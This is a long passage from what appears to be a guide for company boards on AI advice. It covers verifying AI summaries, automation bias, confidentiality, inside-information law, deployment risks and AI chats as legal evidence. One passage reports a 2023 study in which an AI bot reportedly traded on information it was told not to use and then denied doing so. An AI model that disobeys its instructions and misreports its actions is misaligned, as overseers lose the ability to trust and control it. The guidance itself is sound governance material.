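Repeating a question also does not expose a bias that affects every answer. Charles Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assess about 5,000 listed Chinese companies, according to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*. ChatGPT's share price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its forecast errors were 13% larger. The explanation offered is that its training data contained little of the negative coverage in the Chinese press. Any one of those forecasts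 could have looked sensible. For an important decision, it is therefore worth also asking a second company's model, although two models trained on much the same material can share a bias.

The company secretary can test whether the AI agrees too readily with the board by asking two versions of a question, identical except that one says the board is inclined to approve the takeover and the other says it is inclined to reject it. If the recommendation changes, the board should ignore it, though the facts cited on each side may still be useful.

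Directors can also ask a language model for the strongest case against the deal. It will produce one for almost any proposal, so getting one is not evidence that the deal is bad. The case is useful only if it contains a point that the managers' paper left out and that somebody can check.

Finally, directors should read in full the papers that could change their vote. For the takeover, these include the loan agreement and the valuation, perhaps 60 pages of a 200-page pack. The AI can help find these papers, but it shouldn't choose them alone, because a paper it overlooks will be missing from both the summary and the reading list.

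### How many claims to check

Suppose the AI's summary of Tarnbrook's board pack makes 40 factual claims, and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, whatever happens with the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 30%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.97^40 ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

A tool that is right 97% of the time will produce a summary with at least one mistake for about seven board meetings out of ten. On average, each summary will contain 1.2 mistakes.

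Checking a few claims at random gives little protection. If exactly one of 40 claims is wrong, a director who checks 10 has a 25% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the director would have to check 36.

It is much more efficient for a director to check only the claims that matter to the vote. If the vote depends on six of 40 claims, such as the price, the interest rate and the competitor's profit, the director can check those six and skip details such as the head-office address. An error in the other 34 may go unnoticed, but it is less likely to change the decision.

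Errors often share a cause. If Tarnbrook's tool relies on last year's loan agreement, it may get five claims about the loan wrong. A random check of 10 claims would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of the five, which should lead the checker to the others. Random checks are therefore fairly good at finding a faulty source, but they often miss an isolated error.

The 3% is an assumption, and a company needs a fairly large trial to estimate its own figure. Suppose Tarnbrook checks 100 claims from old summaries and finds no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 3% would produce this result about 5% of the time, so a rate much above 3% is unlikely, but the result does not show that the tool is nearly perfect.

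Checking claims from the AI's summary won't reveal omissions, however many the director checks, because the sample includes only what the AI wrote. The director could instead read random pages of the board pack and look for anything important that the summary lacks. But if a crucial clause appears on only one of 200 pages, a random sample of ten pages has just a 5% chance of including it, so the decisive papers are worth reading in full.

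### How people handle AI advice

All of this relies on people who are willing to disagree with the AI, and experiments on automation bias suggest that this is hard. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

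Expertise therefore reduced the effect, but the effect remained large. A retired engineer on Tarnbrook's board probably knows less about loan terms than those radiologists knew about mammograms. But the engineer can look up the interest rate in the loan agreement, whereas a radiologist has no document that gives the correct grade.

AI can mislead business people in a similar way. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives Nvidia's recent share price and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the others discussed the share with one another, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and confident and made worse forecasts, while the discussion group became more cautious and made better ones.

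The researchers think ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made the executives feel certain, without the scepticism that colleagues provide. The researchers chose Nvidia because its share price had risen so sharply, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025).

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the headline suggests because it concerns a single share. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the optimists would have been more accurate. The increase in confidence is more worrying for boards, because it did not depend on how the share performed. The experiment also compared ChatGPT with discussion, so some of the difference may be due to the benefits of talking to colleagues. Either way, the experiment gives directors a reason to discuss a proposal among themselves before they settle on what the AI told them.

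Training does not necessarily help. In a 2023 experiment by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), ChatGPT made people worse at a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be hard for it. The decline was larger among those given 30 minutes of training on writing prompts and on ChatGPT's limitations. McGlauflin (2023) reports that the training had made them overconfident. A board that sends its directors on a short AI course should therefore test afterwards whether they catch more errors.

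*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better by itself, the people or the AI. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, people tended to make the results worse, presumably because they could not tell which of its answers to overrule.

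Most of those experiments predate today's language models, and few resembled a board meeting. Still, the pattern suggests that directors should overrule the AI when they know something it doesn't, for example that the competitor's founder is about to retire. If they only have a vague feeling that its arithmetic is wrong, it is better to have someone recalculate than to overrule the AI.

### Simulated boards

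A few experiments have let AI do the directors' job instead of advising them. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes one in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton had human and AI boards deliberate on the same business case. Six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots were given the same agendas, according to Stefan Stern, a columnist for the Institute of Directors. The article on the experiment says that language models' advice often goes beyond what overstretched, part-time directors can provide.

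That is believable for preparation, since software can read a whole board pack faster than a director can read the first paper. But the experiment used only one AI board and one case, so it can't establish that an AI board's decisions would turn out better in a real company. It also doesn't show how well a human board would supervise an AI one, which is the more practical question for directors who remain responsible.

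*New research: Human vs AI CEOs* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, a simulation of the car industry, in which AI models beat human participants on profit and market share but did worse when something unpredictable happened. *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) adds that executives outside the laboratory face changing problems, often with insufficient or inaccurate data.

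A board that tests its AI only on routine budgets may get excellent results and then consult it during a bank run or a factory fire, which the tests did not cover. Tarnbrook's trial should therefore include at least one decision the company had to make in a crisis.

### Does human review give false comfort?

Some critics think that requiring a person to review a machine's output can make matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 policies with such a requirement in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are mostly unable to supervise the systems as the policies expect, and that their presence makes it easier to adopt faulty systems and avoid blame for them. Green was writing about public bodies, but his argument also applies to boards. If Tarnbrook tells its lender that directors review all AI analysis, the lender may be reassured,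 even though the review might consist of eight people skimming the same summary.

The mammogram study supports Green, since the radiologists were reviewing the suggestions and still followed many of the bad ones. The sampling arithmetic supports Green too, because a check of ten claims has a 75% chance of missing an isolated error, yet a director who finds all ten correct will feel reassured.

But how people do the review makes a difference. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, which means arranging a task so that people must think before accepting the AI's answer. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who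 simply received the advice with an explanation.

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and it worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants also disliked the designs that helped them most, so a vendor that wants satisfied customers has little incentive to build them into its product, and a board may have to create its own. For example, Tarnbrook's directors could each write down their view of the takeover, and their main worry about it, before they open the AI's analysis.

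INSEAD Knowledge describes a Dutch chair who brought in AI only after her board had reached its conclusions. She had Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-examine four of them. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth more deeply. This order keeps the AI from influencing the directors' initial conclusions, but the three confirmations are weak evidence if the model tends to agree with whatever a board has already decided.

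Green's objection is persuasive against review that consists of reading the AI's answer and judging whether it sounds right. It is much less persuasive against checks that compare the answer with something the AI did not write, such as the loan agreement or a view that a director recorded beforehand. A director can make these checks without being cleverer than the model or resisting its confident tone, for example by looking in the agreement to see whether the interest rate is 8.5%.

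A board can also measure how well it reviews outputs. Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a suitcase. The company secretary could circulate a practice summary of an old board pack, with one figure wrong and one risk left out, and count how many directors find the errors. If only one of the eight does, Tarnbrook should not rely on directors' review to catch such mistakes in a live decision.

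## Keeping board information confidential

Some of the best ways to check AI advice also spread board papers more widely. If Tarnbrook asks a second provider's model about the takeover, that provider also receives the loan agreement, and the saved answers record what worries the board. An AI tool can leak this information to outsiders, such as the provider and its contractors, or to people inside the company who shouldn't see it. A strict contract with the provider helps prevent leaks to outsiders but does little to stop leaks inside the company.

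### The duty of confidentiality

One board pack may contain the highest price Tarnbrook would pay for its competitor, unpublished profit figures, the name of the next chief executive and the findings of a bribery investigation. The competitor's owners could use the price to bargain, and a share trader could make money from the unpublished figures.

English courts impose a duty of confidence on anyone who receives information that they know, or should know, is confidential. The High Court of Justice, in *Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation Ltd v Judge* (2014), treated this as part of a director's duty of loyalty. Sir Paul Judge, a non-executive director of a mining group, also had a letter of appointment that barred him from disclosing what he learned to third parties without the chairman's clearance. An AI provider is a third party. The letter arguably allowed disclosure in the company's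 interests, but a director who used a personal chatbot to save reading time would struggle to rely on that exception.

The case shows that board information can spread widely even without AI. In October 2012 Judge emailed his fellow directors to object to an appointment, comparing the process to a lynch mob. Some directors had their board email sent to other organisations they worked for, so the message reached about 20 addresses and some seven other people. Four days later the *Daily Telegraph* reported it. The company accused Judge of the leak. He denied it and pointed out that any of the recipients could have been responsible. Today, an AI assistant connected to any of those inboxes could also search the email.

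When Judge left the board, the company demanded its documents back. The court held that he did not have to return everything he had received, according to the law firm BDBF. A company that wants departing directors to delete board papers from their AI accounts should therefore say so in the letter of appointment.

Section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act (juris translation) requires members of the management board to keep the company's confidential information secret. According to the law firm SZA, supervisory directors who break confidentiality may owe damages and may also commit a crime.

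### Inside information

Some board information also falls under securities law. The FCA's *Inside information*, a guide from the UK's financial regulator, defines inside information broadly as precise, non-public information about a company or its securities that would be likely to affect the securities' price significantly. If Tarnbrook's shares trade on the London market, its unannounced takeover probably qualifies.

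Article 10 of the *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which the UK has kept in amended form, prohibits disclosing inside information to any other person except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) interprets this exception as covering only necessary disclosures. Disclosure can be unlawful even if nobody trades on the information. In 2022 the FCA fined Sir Christopher Gent, a former non-executive chairman of the medical company ConvaTec, £80,000 for unlawful disclosure, according to its *Primary Market Bulletin 52* (2024).

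It is unclear whether typing inside information into a chatbot counts as disclosing it to another person. A director could argue that nothing has been disclosed until a human reads it. But the provider is a legal person, and its staff may be able to read the conversation. A director who uses a tool under the company's contract has a good defence, because companies routinely share secrets with lawyers, printers and software firms that must keep them confidential. Using a personal account is much harder to defend, especially if an approved tool was available.

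Lewis Silkin reports that in 2026 Britain's Upper Tribunal treated uploading confidential documents to a public AI tool as placing them in the public domain. The case was about legal privilege, not market abuse, and the tribunal's description seems exaggerated, since other users can't normally look up what a director typed. Even so, a careful director should assume that a regulator could take the same view.

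The upload could also force the company to announce its plans. A listed company may delay publishing inside information only while it can keep it confidential, and must otherwise publish as soon as possible. Tarnbrook might have to reveal the takeover before agreeing a price, which could attract a rival bidder. That would depend on who could have read the upload, so the company needs to hear about the mistake within hours. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to verify what was exposed, preserve the evidence, contain the risk and assess whether they must notify anyone. All of this is harder if the director quietly deletes the conversation.

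In the United States, a careless upload alone is less likely to break insider-trading law, because the offence requires someone to buy or sell securities. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026) found no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model. But brokers and investment advisers must have reasonable policies to prevent misuse of inside information, even if nobody trades on it. Other American companies should treat a director's upload as an incident under their disclosure controls, according to a playbook in the National Law Review.

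### What happens to an uploaded document

Suppose a Tarnbrook director uploads the takeover loan agreement to a chatbot. The director's device encrypts the file before sending it to the provider, so others cannot read it on the way. The encryption does not hide the file from the provider, whose software has to decrypt it to extract the text. The software then combines the text with the director's question and runs the model on both. The original file may also still be in the downloads folder on the director's laptop.

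The provider usually saves the file, the question and the answer so that the director can return to the conversation. It may also keep copies to detect misuse. Under some terms, its staff can read conversations, for example if an automated system flags one as suspicious. The provider may also use subcontractors, such as a cloud company that owns the computers, and each could suffer a security breach.

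Some providers also use customers' conversations to train future models. A model trained on the loan agreement would probably not repeat it word for word, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Removing one document's influence after training is difficult. Training takes time, so the takeover may be public before a new model is released, but an allegation against a named employee could remain sensitive for much longer.

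AI providers often keep conversations after users delete them. According to a US law-firm note published by Mondaq, one major provider keeps deleted conversations and "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. A court can order a provider to keep them longer, as one did to OpenAI in 2025 in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The consultancy Redress Compliance says the order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the ChatGPT Team business plan and ordinary use of OpenAI's models through other software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers under whose terms OpenAI stored nothing. The order therefore affected small companies on the Team plan, which might reasonably have expected a paid business plan to delete their conversations. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

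### Four kinds of deployment

| Deployment | Who may hold the board's information | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's personal account | The provider and its subcontractors, on terms the director accepted | None for confidentiality | The company can't control storage, training or deletion |
| Company-wide assistant | The provider and its subcontractors, under the company's contract | The company can set retention and access | Employees use the same assistant, and it may search files they should not see |
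| AI built into a board portal | The portal's vendor, usually with a separate model developer and a cloud company | Board papers stay apart from staff files, with committee permissions already in place | More companies handle the papers |
| Model on the company's own servers | The company itself | No outside AI provider receives the papers | The company's IT staff may have access, and the company must keep the system secure |

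A director's personal AI account gives company secrets little protection. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, covers individuals' personal data, which does not include a takeover price. Directors can often turn off training in the settings, but Tarnbrook cannot check that they have. The Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex, the commission responsible for Germany's corporate governance code, says in its non-binding guidance *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Aufsichtsrat* (2026) that directors may use chatbots available on the market only for general, non-confidential questions, and that companies should provide secure tools instead.

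Business terms are better, but they differ between products. In terms updated in January 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default. It lets customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and two specialised versions control how long it keeps their data, but does not list ChatGPT Business among the plans with this control. Tarnbrook should therefore check the exact plan and whether an administrator has opted in to training.

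The strictest terms are called *zero data retention*. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their questions or the model's responses after processing them, and that its staff cannot review them. The promise applies to companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, but not to a director who opens ChatGPT in a browser. Tarnbrook could benefit if it built its own tool or if its portal vendor had such terms.

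Data retention terms can change with the model. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It later relaxed the policy for eligible customers. Providers have a reason to keep data, because some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations. OpenAI is testing a system meant to detect such patterns without keeping the conversations. A board that has approved a tool should check the terms again before moving to a newer model.

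Running a model on the company's own servers gives the most control over outside access, though the German commission notes that in-house systems take considerable effort. A company with weak security could easily make its papers less safe by moving them in-house from a specialist provider. For a company of Tarnbrook's size, a board portal with strict terms is probably the better choice. The portal's separate document store also reduces the risk of leaks inside the company.

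### Leaks inside the company

A company-wide AI assistant can usually search every file its user can open, and many employees have access to more than they realise. Suppose Tarnbrook's company secretary saves a draft board pack in a folder that is open to all staff because the finance team once needed a spreadsheet there. A junior employee would once have had to know where to look, but can now ask the assistant, "Are we buying another company?" and get a summary of the takeover.

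In *The AI Insider Problem*, the compliance consultancy ACA Group warns of this and recommends testing whether AI tools can retrieve restricted documents. Tarnbrook could set up a test account with a junior employee's permissions and use it to ask the AI tool about acquisitions, executive pay and the next chief executive. It should repeat the test after changing permissions, because some tools search a separate copy of the documents that may still have the old permissions.

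Restricting access to obviously sensitive papers may not be enough, because facts that are harmless separately can become inside information when combined. An AI assistant that never opens a board paper might still infer from a valuer's invoice, a bank's enquiry and the chief executive's travel bookings that Tarnbrook is about to buy its competitor.

Confidentiality labels can also fail. In January 2026 customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says Microsoft blamed a coding error that let the assistant pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft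 has since deployed a fix.

Those folders normally belong to the person asking, so the fault would not usually have let one employee read another's email. It still matters for boards because a company secretary who emails board packs keeps copies in those folders. An assistant could put confidential material from them into an unlabelled summary, and the company secretary might forward it without noticing the confidential material.

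Labels can leave content open to Copilot even when the software works as designed. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps remains available to it elsewhere, including in Teams and Copilot Chat. A company secretary who tests a label only in Word could wrongly conclude that it works everywhere.

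Committees also need to keep some information from one another. Tarnbrook's nomination committee may be planning to replace the chief executive, who sits on the main board and uses the same AI tool. If all committees share one document store, the tool could retrieve the succession paper in response to an innocent question about the spring agenda. Michael and colleagues describe a similar risk at financial firms that put documents from several deals into a shared store, where an AI agent can retrieve or infer secrets from the wrong deal.

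An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal committee papers is weak protection. Michael and colleagues describe a 2023 British study in which an AI bot reportedly ignored an instruction not to trade on certain information and then denied having done so. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, but it is safer for the software to check the user's permissions before the search and withhold forbidden passages from the model, so that it cannot quote them.

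An AI assistant can reveal confidential information even when it refuses a request. The EU's highest court held in 2026 that telling someone that a person is on an *insider list* (the company's record of who has access to inside information) and may not trade can itself be inside information. This was so even though the message gave no reason, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJEU confirms insider list notifications can constitute inside information* (2026). An assistant that replies "You do not have access to the takeover papers" reveals that there is a takeover. It should give the same reply it would give if the papers did not exist. But a director whom the system has blocked by mistake may then conclude that there is nothing to read, so directors also need a separate list of the papers they are entitled to see.

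A director who sits on two boards can carry information between them. Suppose a Tarnbrook director is also on the board of one of the competitor's suppliers and uses the supplier's AI tool to summarise Tarnbrook's papers. The supplier's IT staff may then be able to read about the takeover. A personal AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations could also use Tarnbrook's plans when the director asks about the supplier's sales. The director should use each company's tool only for that company's papers. The usual rules on conflicts of interest still apply, because the director will know Tarnbrook's plans even when using separate tools.

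### Safeguards and their gaps

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools only | Board papers going to providers with no contract with the company | Directors may ignore the rule or be unable to open the approved tool |
| No-training terms | Future models learning from board papers | Storage, staff access and security breaches |
| Short or zero retention | A thief finding years of old conversations | Court orders to keep data, and copies held elsewhere |
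| Separate storage | Employees finding board papers through the general assistant | Copies in email and on directors' devices |
| Role-based access, which depends on a person's job or committee | People opening papers meant for others | Wrong or outdated permissions, and authorised people who leak |
| Redaction | Names and account numbers reaching the provider | Other details that identify the company or deal |
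| Access logs | Leaks going undetected | The leak may already have happened, and the logs contain secrets themselves |

An approved tool has to be convenient, or directors will use something else. The National Law Review describes a hypothetical director who can't open the company's tool on his phone on the way to a board meeting, so he pastes the details of an unannounced acquisition into his personal ChatGPT account. A rule against this would have helped less than a tool that worked on the phone. Deloitte found that many companies have not formally enabled AI for board work, so their directors may have no approved tool.

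Redacted papers can still contain enough detail to identify the companies involved. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released a model that finds personal details, such as names and bank account numbers, in text. Such a tool could remove the chief executive's name from Tarnbrook's papers. But if the text still mentions £20 million of debt, a new £28 million loan and the competitor's main factory, someone who knows the industry could probably identify both companies. If the director removes those figures too, the AI can no longer assess whether Tarnbrook can afford the debt. Redaction therefore works better for a general question about why takeovers fail than for advice on a particular deal.

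Some providers let customers manage their own encryption keys. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes this as an extra layer of security for stored data. If Tarnbrook withdraws the key, the provider should no longer be able to read the stored files. But while a director is using the tool, the provider's computers still have to process readable text.

For most boards, separate storage and well-tested permissions are likely to matter more than sophisticated encryption. The company-wide assistant may have thousands of users, any of whom could come across a misplaced board paper without breaking into anything.

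### Letting reviewers see the records

Supervising the use of AI requires records that a company has reasons not to keep, because they contain confidential information. If the provider retains nothing, Tarnbrook must keep its own log to find out whether managers asked about the takeover ten times and showed the board only the best answer. ACA Group recommends recording who used the tool, which sources it searched, what they uploaded and what it produced. For the takeover, that log would contain most of the secrets in the board pack. An auditor checking an answer will also need the documents it was based on.

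Each reviewer is another person who could leak. Suppose 12 people know about the takeover and each has a 1% chance of revealing it by accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

With five reviewers added, the chance of a leak rises to about 16%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but a company should hesitate before giving a whole audit team access to a live deal. Reviewers who can read the log may also have to go on the insider list. The market abuse rules, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of Advocate General*, require companies to list people who work for them and have access to inside information.

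Tarnbrook could reduce the risk by dividing the log in two. One part would show who asked questions, when and how many times, and which documents the tool searched, with code names in place of revealing titles. An auditor could use it to find the managers' ten attempts without reading about the deal. The other part would contain the questions, passages and answers, and opening it would require two people's approval and a recorded reason.

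The first part would not be enough to check the advice itself. It could show that the tool searched last year's loan agreement, but not that the tool misreported the interest rate in this year's. Somebody therefore has to compare the answer with the papers before the vote, and it should be someone who already has access to them, such as the company secretary. The external auditor can usually wait until the takeover is public, when a leak would do less harm.

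Waiting works less well if Tarnbrook abandons the deal, because the price it was willing to pay might remain sensitive for years, particularly if it hopes to bid again. Tarnbrook would then have to either give the auditor access while the information was still secret or leave part of the AI's work without an outside check. A reasonable compromise would be to let one auditor read the records inside the company's system but not download them.

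## Prompts, transcripts and minutes as evidence

A board that considered a takeover ten years ago left behind a board pack, a few pages of minutes and perhaps some handwritten notes. A board that uses AI may also leave every question its directors typed, every draft of the answers and, if a meeting assistant was running, a full transcript of the meeting. Katten's *Every Prompt Leaves A Record* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that people now ask AI things they would once have asked a colleague or a lawyer. If a Tarnbrook director asks a colleague in person, "Could we get out of this loan if the deal goes wrong?", the question leaves no record, but if the director types it into a chatbot, an opponent's lawyer may later read it aloud in court.

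In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, including damaging ones, a process called discovery in America and disclosure in England. According to Katten, American courts treat AI conversations much like emails. A company must produce those it controls, even if they sit on the provider's servers, and a director's ability to export a conversation may be enough to show control. The opponent can also subpoena the provider, and prosecutors can get a search warrant. In Delaware, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect the board's minutes and the materials it received, so they may see an AI summary from the board pack before suing.

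### Krafton's deleted conversations

The Krafton case shows how AI conversations can become evidence of motive. Krafton had bought a games studio and might owe up to $250 million more under an *earnout*, a payment that depends on later sales. The contract left the studio's leaders in charge and let Krafton dismiss them only for serious misconduct. In May 2025 Krafton forecast an earnout of about $192 million.

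*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the Delaware judgment, reconstructs how Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, consulted ChatGPT on 2 June, after a colleague had warned him against dismissing the studio's leaders. ChatGPT answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, Kim set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal or take over the studio.

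ChatGPT later drew up a strategy in case there was no deal. It advised Krafton to present itself to fans as the defender of quality, lock down the studio's publishing rights and assemble material for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of this advice. On 1 July it dismissed the three leaders for allegedly planning to release their next game too early.

Krafton dropped that reason during the lawsuit and offered others. Judge Will found that these were pretexts for avoiding payment and ordered the company to reinstate the studio's chief executive. The parties have since settled. According to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win*, the studio's staff will get larger bonuses and its chief executive will leave after all.

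Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The court still learned the gist of the advice, because he had told his colleague about ChatGPT's answer in a Slack message and sent the later strategy to another executive.

*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) treats the AI conversations as central to Krafton's defeat. Kim's ordinary messages probably hurt Krafton's case at least as much. He complained in them that the contract was a bad deal and that he would look like a "pushover", and the judge cited them along with notes of a meeting. But the ChatGPT strategy was unusually useful evidence because it listed the steps before Krafton took them.

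The case should also worry directors with better intentions. Suppose a Tarnbrook director asks an AI how the company could avoid paying the competitor's owners, sees that its suggestions are dishonest and drops them. The log would contain the suggestions but no sign that the director rejected them. A one-line note explaining why the director did so would help a great deal.

### What privilege covers

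Privilege lets a company withhold some confidential documents from an opponent or a court. American and English law each have one protection for legal advice and another for preparing a case.

| Protection | What it covers | Must a lawyer be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| US attorney-client privilege | Confidential communications between client and lawyer, made to get or give legal advice | Yes |
| US work product | Material prepared because someone expects litigation | Judges disagree |
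| English legal advice privilege | Confidential communications between client and lawyer whose dominant purpose is legal advice | Yes |
| English litigation privilege | Confidential communications and documents whose dominant purpose is litigation that has started or is reasonably in prospect | No |

Ordinary business advice falls outside all four. In a 2018 dispute over West Ham United's stadium, the English Court of Appeal held that privilege did not protect emails in which board members discussed a commercial proposal for settling the case. A director's question to an AI about the price of a competitor is even less connected to litigation, so it has very little chance of protection.

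### The *Heppner* ruling

Bradley Heppner, an executive, faced charges of defrauding a listed company's investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used the public version of Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI found 31 of these documents when it searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them, and knew of no earlier decision on the question.

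Judge Rakoff held that Claude's not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim to attorney-client privilege. He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' questions and Claude's answers, train on them, and disclose data to third parties including government regulators.

The judge found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because his lawyers said he wrote the reports in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The judge thought that if the lawyers had directed him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Sending the reports to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy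 at the time.

A footnote may matter more to boards than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers said he had typed some of their advice into the chatbot, and the judge replied in the footnote that this would have given up any privilege in it. Board packs often contain legal advice. If a Tarnbrook director pastes the solicitors' letter about the takeover into a personal chatbot, an American opponent will argue that the letter is no longer privileged. Tarnbrook could answer that the privilege belongs to the company and one director can't give it up, but it would much prefer to avoid the dispute.

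Critics think the ruling goes too far. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, ask whether a defendant who relies on an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the judge's reasoning on privilege. As its title suggests, people converse with generative AI, which makes it less like a word processor and more like a third party.

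The confidentiality argument depends on the provider's terms, so it would be weaker if a company used the tool under a strict contract, but the argument that an AI is not a lawyer would still apply. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) therefore advises companies that business terms can support a claim of confidentiality but don't create privilege.

### Rulings that point the other way

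On 10 February 2026, the day Judge Rakoff announced his decision in court, a judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion on work product. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused the request. The judge wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that typing material into ChatGPT does not forfeit work product protection, because a litigant loses it only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

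A Colorado court reasoned similarly in *Morgan v. V2X* in March. In June, Fischer (2026) followed that decision in *Assini v Hayward* and cancelled a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over a defendant's conversations about the case. Both litigants were representing themselves, so neither had a lawyer who could have directed the work.

The case closest to a company's situation is *Tate Group Automotive*, also from June, in the Texas Business Court. The judge read the ChatGPT conversations of a company's principal, who was not a lawyer, and protected most of them. National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* explains that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", so it does not require a lawyer's involvement. The judge still ordered the company to hand over everything it had received in discovery and then shared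 with ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Texas Judge Suggests Non-Lawyer AI ‘Chats’ May Be Protected Attorney Work Product*.

Not every state court agrees. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* reports that a Massachusetts court refused to protect ChatGPT material, partly because the tool was not the litigant's "representative" under the state's rule. Courts may also protect only part of a conversation. In September a federal court in Nevada protected an expert witness's questions to ChatGPT, which revealed his thinking, but made him disclose its summaries of past cases, which he had considered in forming his opinion (National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book*).

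These decisions conflict with *Heppner* less than the headlines suggest, because they protect preparation for a lawsuit and none of them treats a chatbot as a lawyer. A director who asks an AI about the risks of a takeover is usually not preparing for a lawsuit, so even the broadest of these rulings wouldn't protect the conversation. Boards should assume that an opponent in a lawsuit will be able to read ordinary conversations with an advisory AI.

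If Tarnbrook wants AI help with a legal question, its lawyers should direct the work, use an approved tool and keep the results separate from the business analysis. That gives the company its best argument for privilege in the United States, though Judge Rakoff said only that it might "arguably" succeed. In England, litigation privilege could cover a director's own preparation for a dispute if the tool kept it confidential. A public chatbot would be risky there too, given the Upper Tribunal's view that uploading a document to one places it in the public domain.

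### Deleted data and legal holds

In May 2025, a judge in copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations. The order applied even if a privacy law required deletion, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A second judge upheld it over OpenAI's objection that it would have to keep billions of conversations.

Kim consulted ChatGPT in June 2025, while that order was in force. Depending on his type of account, OpenAI may have had to keep the conversation he deleted. Other litigants would still have needed their own subpoena or court order to obtain it. But Rakoff notes that in January 2026 a court in the same litigation held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with a platform that retains them in its normal business.

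Companies also have their own duty to preserve evidence, which in the United States begins when they reasonably anticipate litigation. In England, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, including those that a routine deletion schedule would destroy. The company then issues a *legal hold*, an instruction to everyone involved to stop deleting relevant documents.

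Suppose the competitor's owners write to Tarnbrook threatening to sue over the way it conducted the negotiations. The company secretary should act the same day:

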